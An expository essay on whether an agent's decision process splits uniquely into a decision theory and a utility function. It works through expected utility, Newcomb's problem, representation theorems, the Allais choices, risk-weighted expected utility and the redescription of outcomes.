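# Separating a decision process into a decision theory and a utility function

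## The two parts of a decision, and what a clean split would be

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they care about what happens but are unsure what will. Most explanations of a choice assume that the agent has a set of wants and a way of combining them with beliefs to select an action. Philosophers and economists represent the wants as a utility function and call the way of selecting an action a decision theory. People find this division natural and rarely defend it, even though it is not obvious that an agent's behaviour fits only one such pair, that either half could change while the other stays the same, or that anything inside the agent corresponds to the two halves.

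*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path towards the Vegetarian Cafe, then turns left and ends up in a doughnut shop. An identical doughnut shop is slightly nearer to her starting point, so her route is a poor one whichever food she wanted. She may have wanted to eat at the cafe and planned badly, because she did not foresee how tempting doughnuts would be from a few steps away. Or she may have wanted something else, such as variety or a longer walk, and planned well.

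Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to score explanations of Alice's path and of a related one. They scored temptation highest for Alice's path. The path alone is consistent with either explanation, but these people had also watched two earlier trips that suggested the agent liked the cafe, and they knew the agent had accurate information about the restaurants.

### Wants, beliefs and the rule between them

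A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it can face. Alice's walk is one small part of her policy, which also covers what she would do if the doughnut shop were shut or if she started from the other end of town.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much the agent wants each, but the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The two scales represent the same wants, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures, so they don't count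 as rival accounts of what the traveller wants.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. Its counterpart to a utility function is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action.

A *decision theory* is a rule that takes beliefs, utilities and options and returns a choice. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize this as options plus probabilities plus values yielding a recommendation. On the standard view, beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, though some philosophers dispute this. The view works only if it tacitly assumes that every agent uses the same decision theory.

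Beliefs are the third ingredient, and an observer who leaves them out will misread what the agent wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a task where an agent starts in a room from which it can see only a Chinese restaurant. It walks through a second room into a third, finds the Japanese restaurant there closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The agent could not have known about the closure until it arrived, so turning back is not evidence against a taste for Japanese food, and the long walk there is evidence of a strong one. If the Japanese restaurant had been open, the same steps would not fit any strong preference.

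The standard way to combine the ingredients is *expected utility*. For an option A and the possible states of the world s,

EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) × u(A, s)

where P(s) is the probability that the agent gives to the state and u(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, applies the formula to someone with an appointment to keep. Walking makes her a little late whatever the traffic, which she values at −1. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic. At even odds the bus scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which beats −1, so she takes it. Once she thinks heavy traffic more than two-thirds likely, she should walk. Her utilities and her rule are the same in both cases; only a belief has moved.

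The same preferences can be divided into beliefs and wants in more than one way. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the observation that if a probability function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, then two probability functions can too, mixed together so that neither is plainly "the beliefs". The bus passenger illustrates a similar point more simply. Suppose we lower her probability of heavy traffic from 1/2 to 1/4, double all her utilities in heavy traffic, and multiply all her utilities in light traffic by two-thirds. The bus still scores −0.5, walking still scores −1, and any other option also keeps its score. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she thinks heavy traffic is likely or cares more about everything that happens in it.

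Leonard Savage blocked this move by assumption in his 1954 theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences. Bradley explains that Savage required the desirability of a consequence to be independent of the state in which it occurs. Given this assumption, the probabilities are unique, but an observer who doubts it has no guarantee that they are.

Researchers who study learning systems often split a decision process differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a *planner* as any function from reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of an agent's rationality and biases, so it includes the agent's decision theory, its lapses in following that theory and, in effect, its mistaken beliefs. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π when p(R)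 = π, and such a pair is called a *decomposition* of π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of the policy is not enough to determine a unique decomposition.

### What a decision theory contains

A decision theory has internal structure, and people who argue about one piece of it often agree on the rest.

The *evaluation rule* scores a gamble, given its possible outcomes and their probabilities. One such rule, expected utility, takes the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Another might give the worst outcome extra weight. Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* distinguishes consistency in desires and beliefs from consistency in the norm that connects the two to preferences. She herself thinks that norm is partly up to the agent, as desires are. A defender of expected utility can often reply by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that an apparent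 departure from the rule becomes an unusual preference.

The *supposition rule* determines what to suppose about the world when considering an option. It makes no difference in the bus example, because the passenger's choice is unconnected to the traffic. Where the choice and the state are connected, she has to decide which probability to use in the formula. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work, uses P(s | A), the probability of the state given the news that one has chosen A. *Causal decision theory* (CDT), in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version, uses the probability that s would obtain if one were to do A, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The probabilities depend on the option in both theories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT takes the dependence to be causal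 and not merely evidential. James Joyce later proved a single representation theorem that covers both theories, which is a good reason to treat the supposition rule as a separate component that can be changed without changing the averaging.

A decision theory also needs a *rule for choices over time*, which settles how a plan made now affects later choices. Alice's trouble comes from this rule. Evans and colleagues model her as discounting future goods steeply at first and then more slowly. One version of the model divides a good's value by 1 + d, where d is the delay. With d in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both sums are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

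Alice is *naive*, meaning she plans as if her later self will rank the options as she does now. Beth, another agent in the same study, has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid it. One could argue either that steep discounting is part of what Alice and Beth want or that it is part of how they pursue it.

Other agents handle time differently. A *resolute* agent carries out her earlier plan even if she would now prefer to abandon it. An agent making an *updateless choice* picks a whole policy as if she had not yet observed anything. Suppose a coin has landed tails and a stranger asks for money. He truthfully says that if it had landed heads, he would have paid a large prize to anyone disposed to pay him on tails. An agent who reasons from what she now knows has nothing to gain by paying, but she may well pay if she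 follows the policy that looked best before the toss. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which LessWrong's *Decision theory* index page dates to August 2009.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for distinguishing the two supposition rules is *Newcomb's problem*. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it.

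An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. He is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. For simplicity, we assume utility equals dollars.

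| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT the agent asks what to expect on learning that she has made each choice:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So she takes one box. With these sums, she would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% reliable.

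Under CDT, the agent reasons that her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. Let q be her probability that it contains the million. She must use the same q for both options, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she doesn't need to know q.

The dispute has not ended. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave richer. The usual reply, which Buchak records, is that the predictor is in effect rewarding people for being irrational. Two-boxers also rely on different arguments. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle behind the standard case for two-boxing, then defend two-boxing with a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

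The two agents in this problem want money equally, agree about the predictor's record, agree that the boxes are already full or empty, and both average over outcomes. They still choose differently, apparently only because their supposition rules differ. The rule for choices over time can produce the same divergence. An updateless agent who compares policies from a standpoint before the prediction takes one box, because from there a policy of one-boxing brings the million nine times in ten.

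### Three tests of a clean split

A split is *unique* if only one pair of decision theory and utility function fits the agent, ignoring harmless rescaling of the utility function. Whether a split is unique depends on whether the pair must fit a handful of choices, the entire policy, or the policy plus facts about the agent's inner workings. A utility function or decision theory is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an observer with unlimited data of that kind could recover it.

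A split passes the *independence* test if each part can vary while the other stays fixed. The most famous defence of the idea that the parts are independent comes from David Hume. He held that reason can find fault with someone's choice of means but not with her ends. Even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, he thought, is not contrary to reason. If Hume was right, any utility function can go with any decision theory. Newcomb's problem looks like a clean case, because the agent's wants stay the same while the decision theory changes. A harder case is an agent who wants, among other things, to have decided cautiously. Nobody can state that want without mentioning her decision rule, and replacing the rule changes whether she gets what she wants.

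*Internal reality* is the test of whether the two parts correspond to anything in the agent. Philosophers disagree about this even for humans. Buchak calls the view that utility refers to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, *psychological realism*, and the view that it refers to no real entity *formalism*. Commenters under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* argue over a dog that stops barking after it barks and is jabbed with a hot poker. One says the dog has learned that barking leads to pain, which is a new belief, and dislikes pain as much as before. Another replies that the likelier mechanism is a weaker connection to whatever neurons produce the bark, which is neither a belief nor a value. The first commenter defends the model as giving insight into what the dog does, and does not claim that anyone would find a utility function by cutting the dog open. The model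 could give that insight even if the dog fails the test of internal reality.

An agent can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an engineer writes a chess program with one module that scores positions and another that searches for the move leading to the best score. The program passes on independence because she can replace either module without changing the other, and it passes on internal reality because both modules are in the code. But the split is not unique if we see only the program's moves, because a program that gave every position the opposite score and searched for the worst would make the same moves.

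In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms, she can be represented as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which is unique up to rescaling. A formalist can accept this theorem and still deny that the function's values refer to anything in the agent's head.

### Who needs the split

Predicting an agent often requires only its policy. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his next cigarette very well and still fail to identify what he values. That model could not be relied on to advise him, because good advice depends on whether smoking is what he wants or goes against what he wants.

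Evaluating an agent also requires the split. Buchak's example is a car buyer who would pay $200 more for a car with a radio, but would not pay $200 to have a radio installed in a car that came without one. These preferences are inconsistent, and she could fix that by giving up either one. We need to know what she desires to tell which change would respect her desires and which would revise them. The same goes for calling someone weak-willed. If a woman usually gets up at seven to run but sometimes sleeps through the alarm, most people would say that she prefers to run and occasionally fails to act on that preference. That criticism assumes she still prefers to run on the mornings when she stays in bed.

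Builders of artificial agents have practical reasons for wanting the reward function and not just the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the machine may have to outperform the humans it learns from, work in environments where nobody has watched a human act, or be open to inspection. A machine that copies a human's policy also copies the human's mistakes. With the reward function, it could pursue the same ends by better means, provided that whoever inferred the function had attributed the mistakes to the human's decision process and not to the reward function.

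## Attitudes to risk: in the utilities or in the rule?

Someone may turn down a gamble at good odds because she doesn't care much about the larger prize, or because she cares about it a great deal but gives extra weight to the chance of losing. In the first case her caution belongs to her utility function, and in the second it belongs to her evaluation rule. Decision theorists have proved theorems that recover a utility function from an agent's preferences and show that no other fits. These theorems don't settle which case she is in, because each one assumes an evaluation rule.

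### What the representation theorems prove

A *representation theorem* says that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she ranks her options exactly as if she were maximizing some quantity, usually expected utility. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* compares the main versions, which differ in what they assume.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given and derive only the utilities. Their agent ranks lotteries. She must be able to compare any two of them, and her preferences must not form a cycle. She must also satisfy *independence*, which means that her preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery. Suppose she would rather play for a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer than for a 20% chance of a pint. If she hears that tonight's game may be cancelled, she should still prefer to play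 for the pitcher.

Savage derives the probabilities as well. His agent ranks acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. He replaces independence with the *sure-thing principle*, which implies that the choice between two acts doesn't depend on states in which they have the same outcome. His theorem requires the agent to rank a very large set of acts, including, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state. She must therefore rank an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

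Jeffrey objected to Savage's separation of acts, states and outcomes, and treated all three as propositions that the agent might learn to be true. Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Their theorem avoids Savage's strange acts but determines less about the agent's probabilities and utilities. Suppose an agent thinks sunshine and rain equally likely and gives sunshine a utility of 1 and rain a utility of −1, so that no news is worth 0. We could instead say that she gives sunshine a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and rain a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. No news is still worth 0, and she still prefers sunshine to no news and no news to rain. We can do the same for every other proposition she might consider by multiplying its probability by 1 + u/2 and dividing its utility u by the same factor, provided that none has a utility of −2 or below. So her preferences don't settle what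 she believes, even if we assume that she maximizes expected utility. Joyce restored uniqueness by adding a relation of "more likely than" to the data, but an observer then needs evidence about her beliefs beyond her preferences.

When the theorems give a unique utility function, it is unique only relative to the assumed rule. In the previous section, we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and inferred from the traveller's indifference that Bangkok is at 3/4. This assumed that she averages utilities weighted by their probabilities. If she instead weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, the same indifference puts Bangkok at 9/16. Changing the zero point or unit cannot turn one scale into the other.

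An observer who saw enough of the traveller's choices could tell those two rules apart, but some rules, when paired with different utilities, lead to exactly the same choices. For example, one agent might give three outcomes the utilities 0, 1 and 2 and rank lotteries by the ordinary average, while another gives them 1, 2 and 4 and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean (each utility is raised to the power of its probability, and the results are multiplied). A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes scores 1 for the first agent and 2 for the second, so both rank it equal to the middle outcome. They agree about every other lottery too, because each of the second agent's utilities is 2 raised to the power of the first agent's. But the step from middle to best is the same size as the step from worst to middle in the first agent's utilities, and twice as large in the second's. A formalist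 won't mind this, since she thinks that utilities refer to nothing in the agent. Anyone who thinks they measure strength of desire needs some reason beyond the agents' choices among lotteries to prefer one rule to the other.

### When an outcome's value depends on the state

Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if she is healthy next year and one that pays $100 if she is ill. An observer who applies the theorem will conclude that she thinks health and illness equally likely. But money may be worth half as much to her when she is ill, perhaps because she would be unable to enjoy spending it. In that case, she thinks illness twice as likely as health.

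The two readings differ by the same kind of adjustment as the bus passenger's two sets of beliefs. No choice changes when we double the weight on illness, halve every utility in that state, and divide the new weights of 1/2 and 1 by their total to get probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

Savage's defenders could treat "$100 while ill" and "$100 while healthy" as different outcomes. But the theorem would then require the agent to have preferences about an act that yields "$100 while ill" in states where she is healthy, and it is hard to see how she could. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that we are arguably such agents.

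### Psychology and norms

Philosophers have often wanted to use the theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to show that we ought to maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither.

Being able to represent someone as having certain beliefs and utilities doesn't show that they actually have them. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate this with a story about Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because a representation theorem derives beliefs and utilities from preferences alone, it assigns him the ones he had before the blow.

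Meacham and Weisberg reject the objection that no such mind is possible because beliefs and desires are too closely tied to preferences. They answer that this is an extra assumption, and that the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. People also give in to temptation when they know it is against their interests. We can always credit the shopper with a special love of bargains, but if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

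They also reject more modest versions of the psychological claim. Other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict human choices better than expected utility does, though expected utility may be roughly true of people. It may be true of people who satisfy all the axioms, but we know of no such people, so we have no evidence about their beliefs and desires. And if we define "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, we have no reason to think the word still refers to what we wanted to know about.

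The argument about norms has the same problem. Even if rationality requires preferences that satisfy the axioms, it follows only that we should be *representable* as expected utility maximizers. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones would maximize his expected utility by drinking the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences match those of a possible puritan who satisfies the axioms, so Jones satisfies them too. To criticize him, we would again need the psychological claim that the theorem's utilities are his real ones.

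David Christensen tried to avoid this assumption by replacing it with the norm that a person should prefer to stake a prize on whatever she thinks more likely. Meacham and Weisberg respond that beliefs can satisfy this norm without being probabilities. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 preserves the order of likelihood, but the impossible gets −1, an even chance gets 0 and a nine-in-ten chance gets 8. Lyle Zynda answers that these are different notations for one state of mind, in which only the order is real. But on this view it makes no sense to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, and we use such facts to explain things such as why she hesitates over some bets and not others.

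The objections are hard to answer using preferences alone. Thoma suggests that realists about utility should support expected utility with arguments that don't depend on the theorems. Buchak suggests that people may come closer to following some other norm, which an interpreter could use to work out their beliefs and desires. Either proposal might succeed, but both require the interpreter to choose a rule before inferring the utilities.

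Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works in the opposite direction, from probabilities and the values of outcomes to what an agent ought to prefer. His first principle is dominance: she should prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. He then adds cases in which she ought to be indifferent, such as when two acts differ only in that each is better than the other by the same amount with the same probability.

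Suppose that one act is worth 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while another is worth 1 either way. Neither dominates. But exchanging the risky act for one worth 1.5 either way would be a fair trade, since the agent would lose 1.5 on heads and gain 1.5 on tails. The act worth 1.5 dominates the act worth 1, so she should prefer the risky act to the act worth 1, as expected utility theory implies. Easwaran shows that, with numerical probabilities and utilities, dominance and fair trades together yield all the preferences that expected utility theory implies between acts of finite expected value on the same set of states.

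A cautious agent can accept dominance and refuse the trade. This approach lets us hold her utilities fixed and say exactly where her rule departs from expected utility. Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view, and he suggests that a modified version of his theory may accommodate sensitivity to risk. But his method takes the sizes of the differences between outcomes as an input, and an observer who sees only choices doesn't have that information.

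### The Allais choices, explained twice

In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices that put pressure on expected utility. A draw from 100 tickets determines the prize:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. But A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. According to the sure-thing principle, anyone who chooses A over B should therefore choose C over D.

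No utility function for money can rescue the pattern. To prefer A to B, an expected utility maximizer needs

0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0)

and to prefer D to C she needs the opposite inequality. If we give $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2, for instance, she would choose B and D.

Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* defends a rule that permits the common pattern. *Risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the value of each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the score is

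u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives any uncertain improvement less weight than its probability. Option B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so with the same utilities it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. A scores 1, so she chooses A over B. C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses D over C.

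A defender of expected utility can reach the same result by changing the outcomes. Winning nothing on option B means having passed up a sure million, and perhaps that is far worse than just winning nothing. If its utility is −10, B scores 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99. Nobody passes up a sure million in choosing between C and D, so their scores do not change.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
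| Expected utility, money only | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| Expected utility, with the redescribed outcome | 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The last two rows lead to the same choices but split the decision process differently between rule and utilities. In the first, the risk-weighted rule is unusual but the agent's wants are ordinary. In the second, which redescribes the outcome, she follows the standard rule but must have a very strong aversion to missing out on a certain million, because she would choose B if that outcome had a utility above −9.

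Further choices could distinguish these two pairs. Suppose we offer her either a 90% chance of $1 million or a 50% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Neither option includes a sure million, so the redescribed outcome does not arise. If she maximizes expected utility, the options score 0.9 and 1, and she chooses the gamble on $5 million. If she follows the risk-weighted rule, they score 0.81 and 0.5, and she chooses the gamble on $1 million. But if she chooses the $1 million gamble, the defender of expected utility could add another outcome, "nothing, after passing up a very likely million", with a utility of −1. The expected utility of the $5 million gamble would then be only 0.5. Her choices can therefore count against his split only if something limits the outcomes he may add.

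### When redescription is legitimate

Some redescriptions are obviously reasonable. Thoma discusses a lottery in which 99 of 100 tickets win a trip to Venice, and the holder of the last ticket either watches a film about Venice at home or sits at home bored. Someone who would normally choose the film over boredom may prefer boredom here, because the film would remind her of the trip she had missed. This preference violates independence if the outcome is described merely as "film about Venice". The disappointment is part of what would happen to her, so any sensible description of the outcome should include it.

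Amartya Sen's polite guest is a similar case. He prefers the second-largest slice of cake, so when there are only two slices, he takes the smaller one. If the host adds a third slice that is larger than both, he takes the slice he left before. His preference between the first two slices seems to have reversed, but "the largest slice on the plate" and "a middling slice" are different outcomes to somebody who cares about manners. Schwarz, in the blog post *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, observes that people who present such cases as counterexamples generally assume that utility depends only on material goods, such as money or cake. The apparent violations, among which he includes Allais's, go away if we distinguish outcomes more finely.

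Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin are much less satisfied with this strategy. They examined it in Sen's case, Allais's case and Daniel Ellsberg's problem about bets with unknown probabilities, and concluded that it is not an easy solution. They think redescription must be backed by a developed theory of the new outcomes, and they found none that worked for Allais's case.

Allais's case is harder than the others because what the agent cares about may not be a feature of any single outcome. Thoma reports Michael Weber's argument that adding disappointment or regret does not remove the violation. She also distinguishes between caring about *feeling* certain and caring about it *being* certain that one gets the million. A feeling can be part of an outcome, but certainty is a property of the whole gamble, since whether a million on ticket 5 was certain depends on what the other 99 tickets would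 have paid. We can still write "a million that was certain" into the outcome, but that puts a fact about the gamble into the utility function, when we were supposed to use the rule to assess gambles.

Schwarz describes an extreme version of this problem, in which an agent's only basic desire is *not* to maximize expected utility. If she has perfect and certain information about her desires, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility. Whatever she does therefore maximizes it, and she can never get what she wants.

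### Does redescription empty the theory?

John Broome's example of Maurice illustrates the worry about unlimited redescription. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which expected utility forbids. The cycle disappears if "home, having turned down the mountains" and "home, having turned down Rome" are different outcomes.

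Outcomes can always be redescribed in this way. If every outcome includes the alternative that the agent turned down, no outcome appears in two different choices, and no set of choices can violate the axioms. Buchak points out that an interpreter could then no longer distinguish an agent who tries to maximize expected utility and makes a mistake from one who has some other aim. He also could not infer anything from her preferences in one situation about her preferences in a slightly different one. The utility function would only list her choices, as a reward function can list the actions of a whole policy.

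The usual reply is to limit the distinctions that an interpreter may draw. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would do so only if the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit only if the outcomes differ in some property that the agent cares about. Maurice could pass any of these tests, since fear of cowardice is an intelligible and perhaps reasonable motive. If he could not say why turning down Rome differs from turning down the mountains, he would probably fail them all, and his preferences would remain circular and still violate the theory.

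These limits have drawbacks. Under Broome's rule, we cannot say what someone wants until we decide which wants are reasonable. Broome has pointed out that this goes against Hume's view of ends. The rule also makes the utility function depend on a standard of rationality. Dreier's and Pettit's rules allow for whatever the agent cares about, but they require knowledge of her mind that her choices may not reveal. For example, Maurice can never face a choice between staying home having turned down Rome and staying home having turned down the mountains. Broome calls preferences between such options *non-practical*.

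The Allais chooser also has non-practical preferences, and they show how redescription can have real content. If missing out on a sure million really is worth −10 to her, then receiving gamble B with no alternative is worth 1.09, because she has passed up nothing, while having a choice between A and B is worth only 1. She should therefore be happier to learn that she will get B without a choice. Under the risk-weighted rule, B alone is worth 0.9901 and the choice is worth 1, so she should be happier to learn that she has the choice. She can't show us which account is true of her by choosing between the two situations, since opting for B alone would itself pass up a sure million. But we could ask her or see how she takes the news, which fits Jeffrey's view of preferences as attitudes to news.

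The charge of emptiness is therefore fair against someone who chooses the new utilities afterwards to match whatever the agent did, but much weaker against someone who says in advance what the agent cares about and accepts evidence other than the disputed choices. The same standard applies to redescriptions of Newcomb's problem that give the one-boxer a special desire to be the sort of person who takes one box.

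### One description for every purpose?

José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no single way of distinguishing outcomes can serve all the purposes for which people use decision theory. They use it to guide their own choices, to assess other people's, and to explain and predict behaviour. Buchak (2009) reviews the book and finds this part of his argument mostly convincing.

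One of his examples, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, involves a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 of them to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options appear as 400 deaths for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people prefer the gamble. If we insist that equivalent descriptions always name the same outcome, we can criticize this reversal, but we can't explain or predict it.

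Frederic Schick proposes letting an outcome's utility depend on how the agent understands it. A surgeon operating on a murderer might give one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives". This helps explain what the surgeon does, but the theory then gives us no basis for saying that he has understood the situation badly. Broome's rule does provide a standard, but to apply it we must already know which preferences are rational. Bermúdez objects that this is what we were supposed to learn from an assessment.

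Bermúdez goes further and claims that the three uses depend on each other, so a theory that cannot serve all of them cannot serve any. Buchak doubts this because, on Bermúdez's own account, assessing an agent includes judging how well the agent set up the decision problem, and the agent cannot use the theory to deliberate about that. A theory could then be good for assessment without being a guide to action. We could instead assess only what the agent does with the facts available. That standard would be weaker, but the agent could also use it as a guide.

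Buchak's position seems better, and it allows different users to want different things from a split. Somebody who only wants to forecast the Allais chooser's next decision can use whichever pair predicts best. Her financial adviser also has to know how she values the outcomes and which rule she should follow. If winning nothing after giving up a sure million would be as bad for her as −10, she is right to choose A. If it would be no worse than any other way of winning nothing, and expected utility is the correct norm, A gives her 0.09 less expected utility than B and the adviser should recommend B. If Buchak is right that the rule is partly up to the agent, the chooser may value the money in the ordinary way and choose A without making a mistake.

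## Cause, evidence and commitment: in the theory or in the wants?

Someone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may follow evidential decision theory and want money. Or she may follow causal decision theory and dislike taking both boxes, perhaps because she finds it greedy. An observer could therefore trace her choice to either her supposition rule or her utility function. The same doubt arises about people who keep promises nobody can enforce, or who cooperate with a partner they could exploit.

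### How a causal agent can imitate an evidential one

Let q be the predictor's reliability, M the prize that may be in the opaque box, and K the sum in the clear box. As before, utility equals dollars. An evidential agent values taking one box at qM and taking both at (1 − q)M + K, so she takes both only if

K > (2q − 1)M

With a 90% reliable predictor and a prize of $1 million, the clear box would have to hold more than $800,000.

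For a causal agent, taking both boxes is always worth K more than taking one. If she dislikes taking both boxes by an amount c, she takes both only if K > c. Setting c at (2q − 1)M makes her switch at the same point as the evidential agent. With a 90% reliable predictor, a dislike equivalent to $800,000 leads her to the evidential agent's choice whatever the sum in the clear box.

The match breaks down if the dislike stays fixed while the predictor changes:

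| Predictor's reliability | Evidential agent takes both boxes if K exceeds | Causal agent with a fixed dislike takes both if K exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $980,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.90 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.60 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.50 | $0 | $800,000 |

If the clear box holds $300,000 and the predictor is 60% reliable, the evidential agent takes both boxes and her imitator leaves the $300,000 behind. Doubling the prize has a similar effect, because it doubles every figure in the middle column but doesn't change the right-hand column. An exact imitator therefore needs a dislike of taking both boxes equal to (2q − 1)M in each new case. This amount is negative if the predictor is usually wrong. At a reliability of 40%, she would have to enjoy taking both boxes as much as receiving $200,000.

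### Is that still a utility over outcomes?

A fixed dislike of taking both boxes is an ordinary want. A dislike that grows with the predictor's reliability is stranger, since the agent ends up with the same boxes and the same money however reliable the predictor was.

We could include the predictor's record in the outcome, since people do care about such things. A chess player, for example, is prouder of beating a grandmaster than of beating a beginner. But the evidential agent's choice depends on how reliable she *thinks* the predictor is. If she wrongly believes that a 90% reliable predictor is right only 60% of the time, she will take both boxes for $300,000. An imitator who shares this mistake needs a dislike worth $200,000, so her utilities must depend on her opinion of the predictor, not on its record. News about the predictor therefore has to change her wants as well as her beliefs,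 whereas news of heavy traffic changed only the bus passenger's beliefs.

By giving the imitator this dislike of taking both boxes, we have copied the evidential calculation into her utility function. An evidential agent expects qM in the opaque box if she learns that she will take one box, and (1 − q)M if she learns that she will take both. Learning that she will take both is therefore worse news by (2q − 1)M, which is exactly how much the imitator dislikes taking both.

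More familiar wants, such as a wish to avoid regret, don't produce this pattern. Suppose a causal agent would feel regret, with disutility c, if she took both boxes and found the opaque one empty. If she expects to take one box, she thinks the opaque box is full with probability q. Taking both would then bring regret with probability 1 − q, so she would do so if K exceeded (1 − q)c. A better predictor raises q, which makes her more willing to take both boxes but makes the evidential agent less willing.

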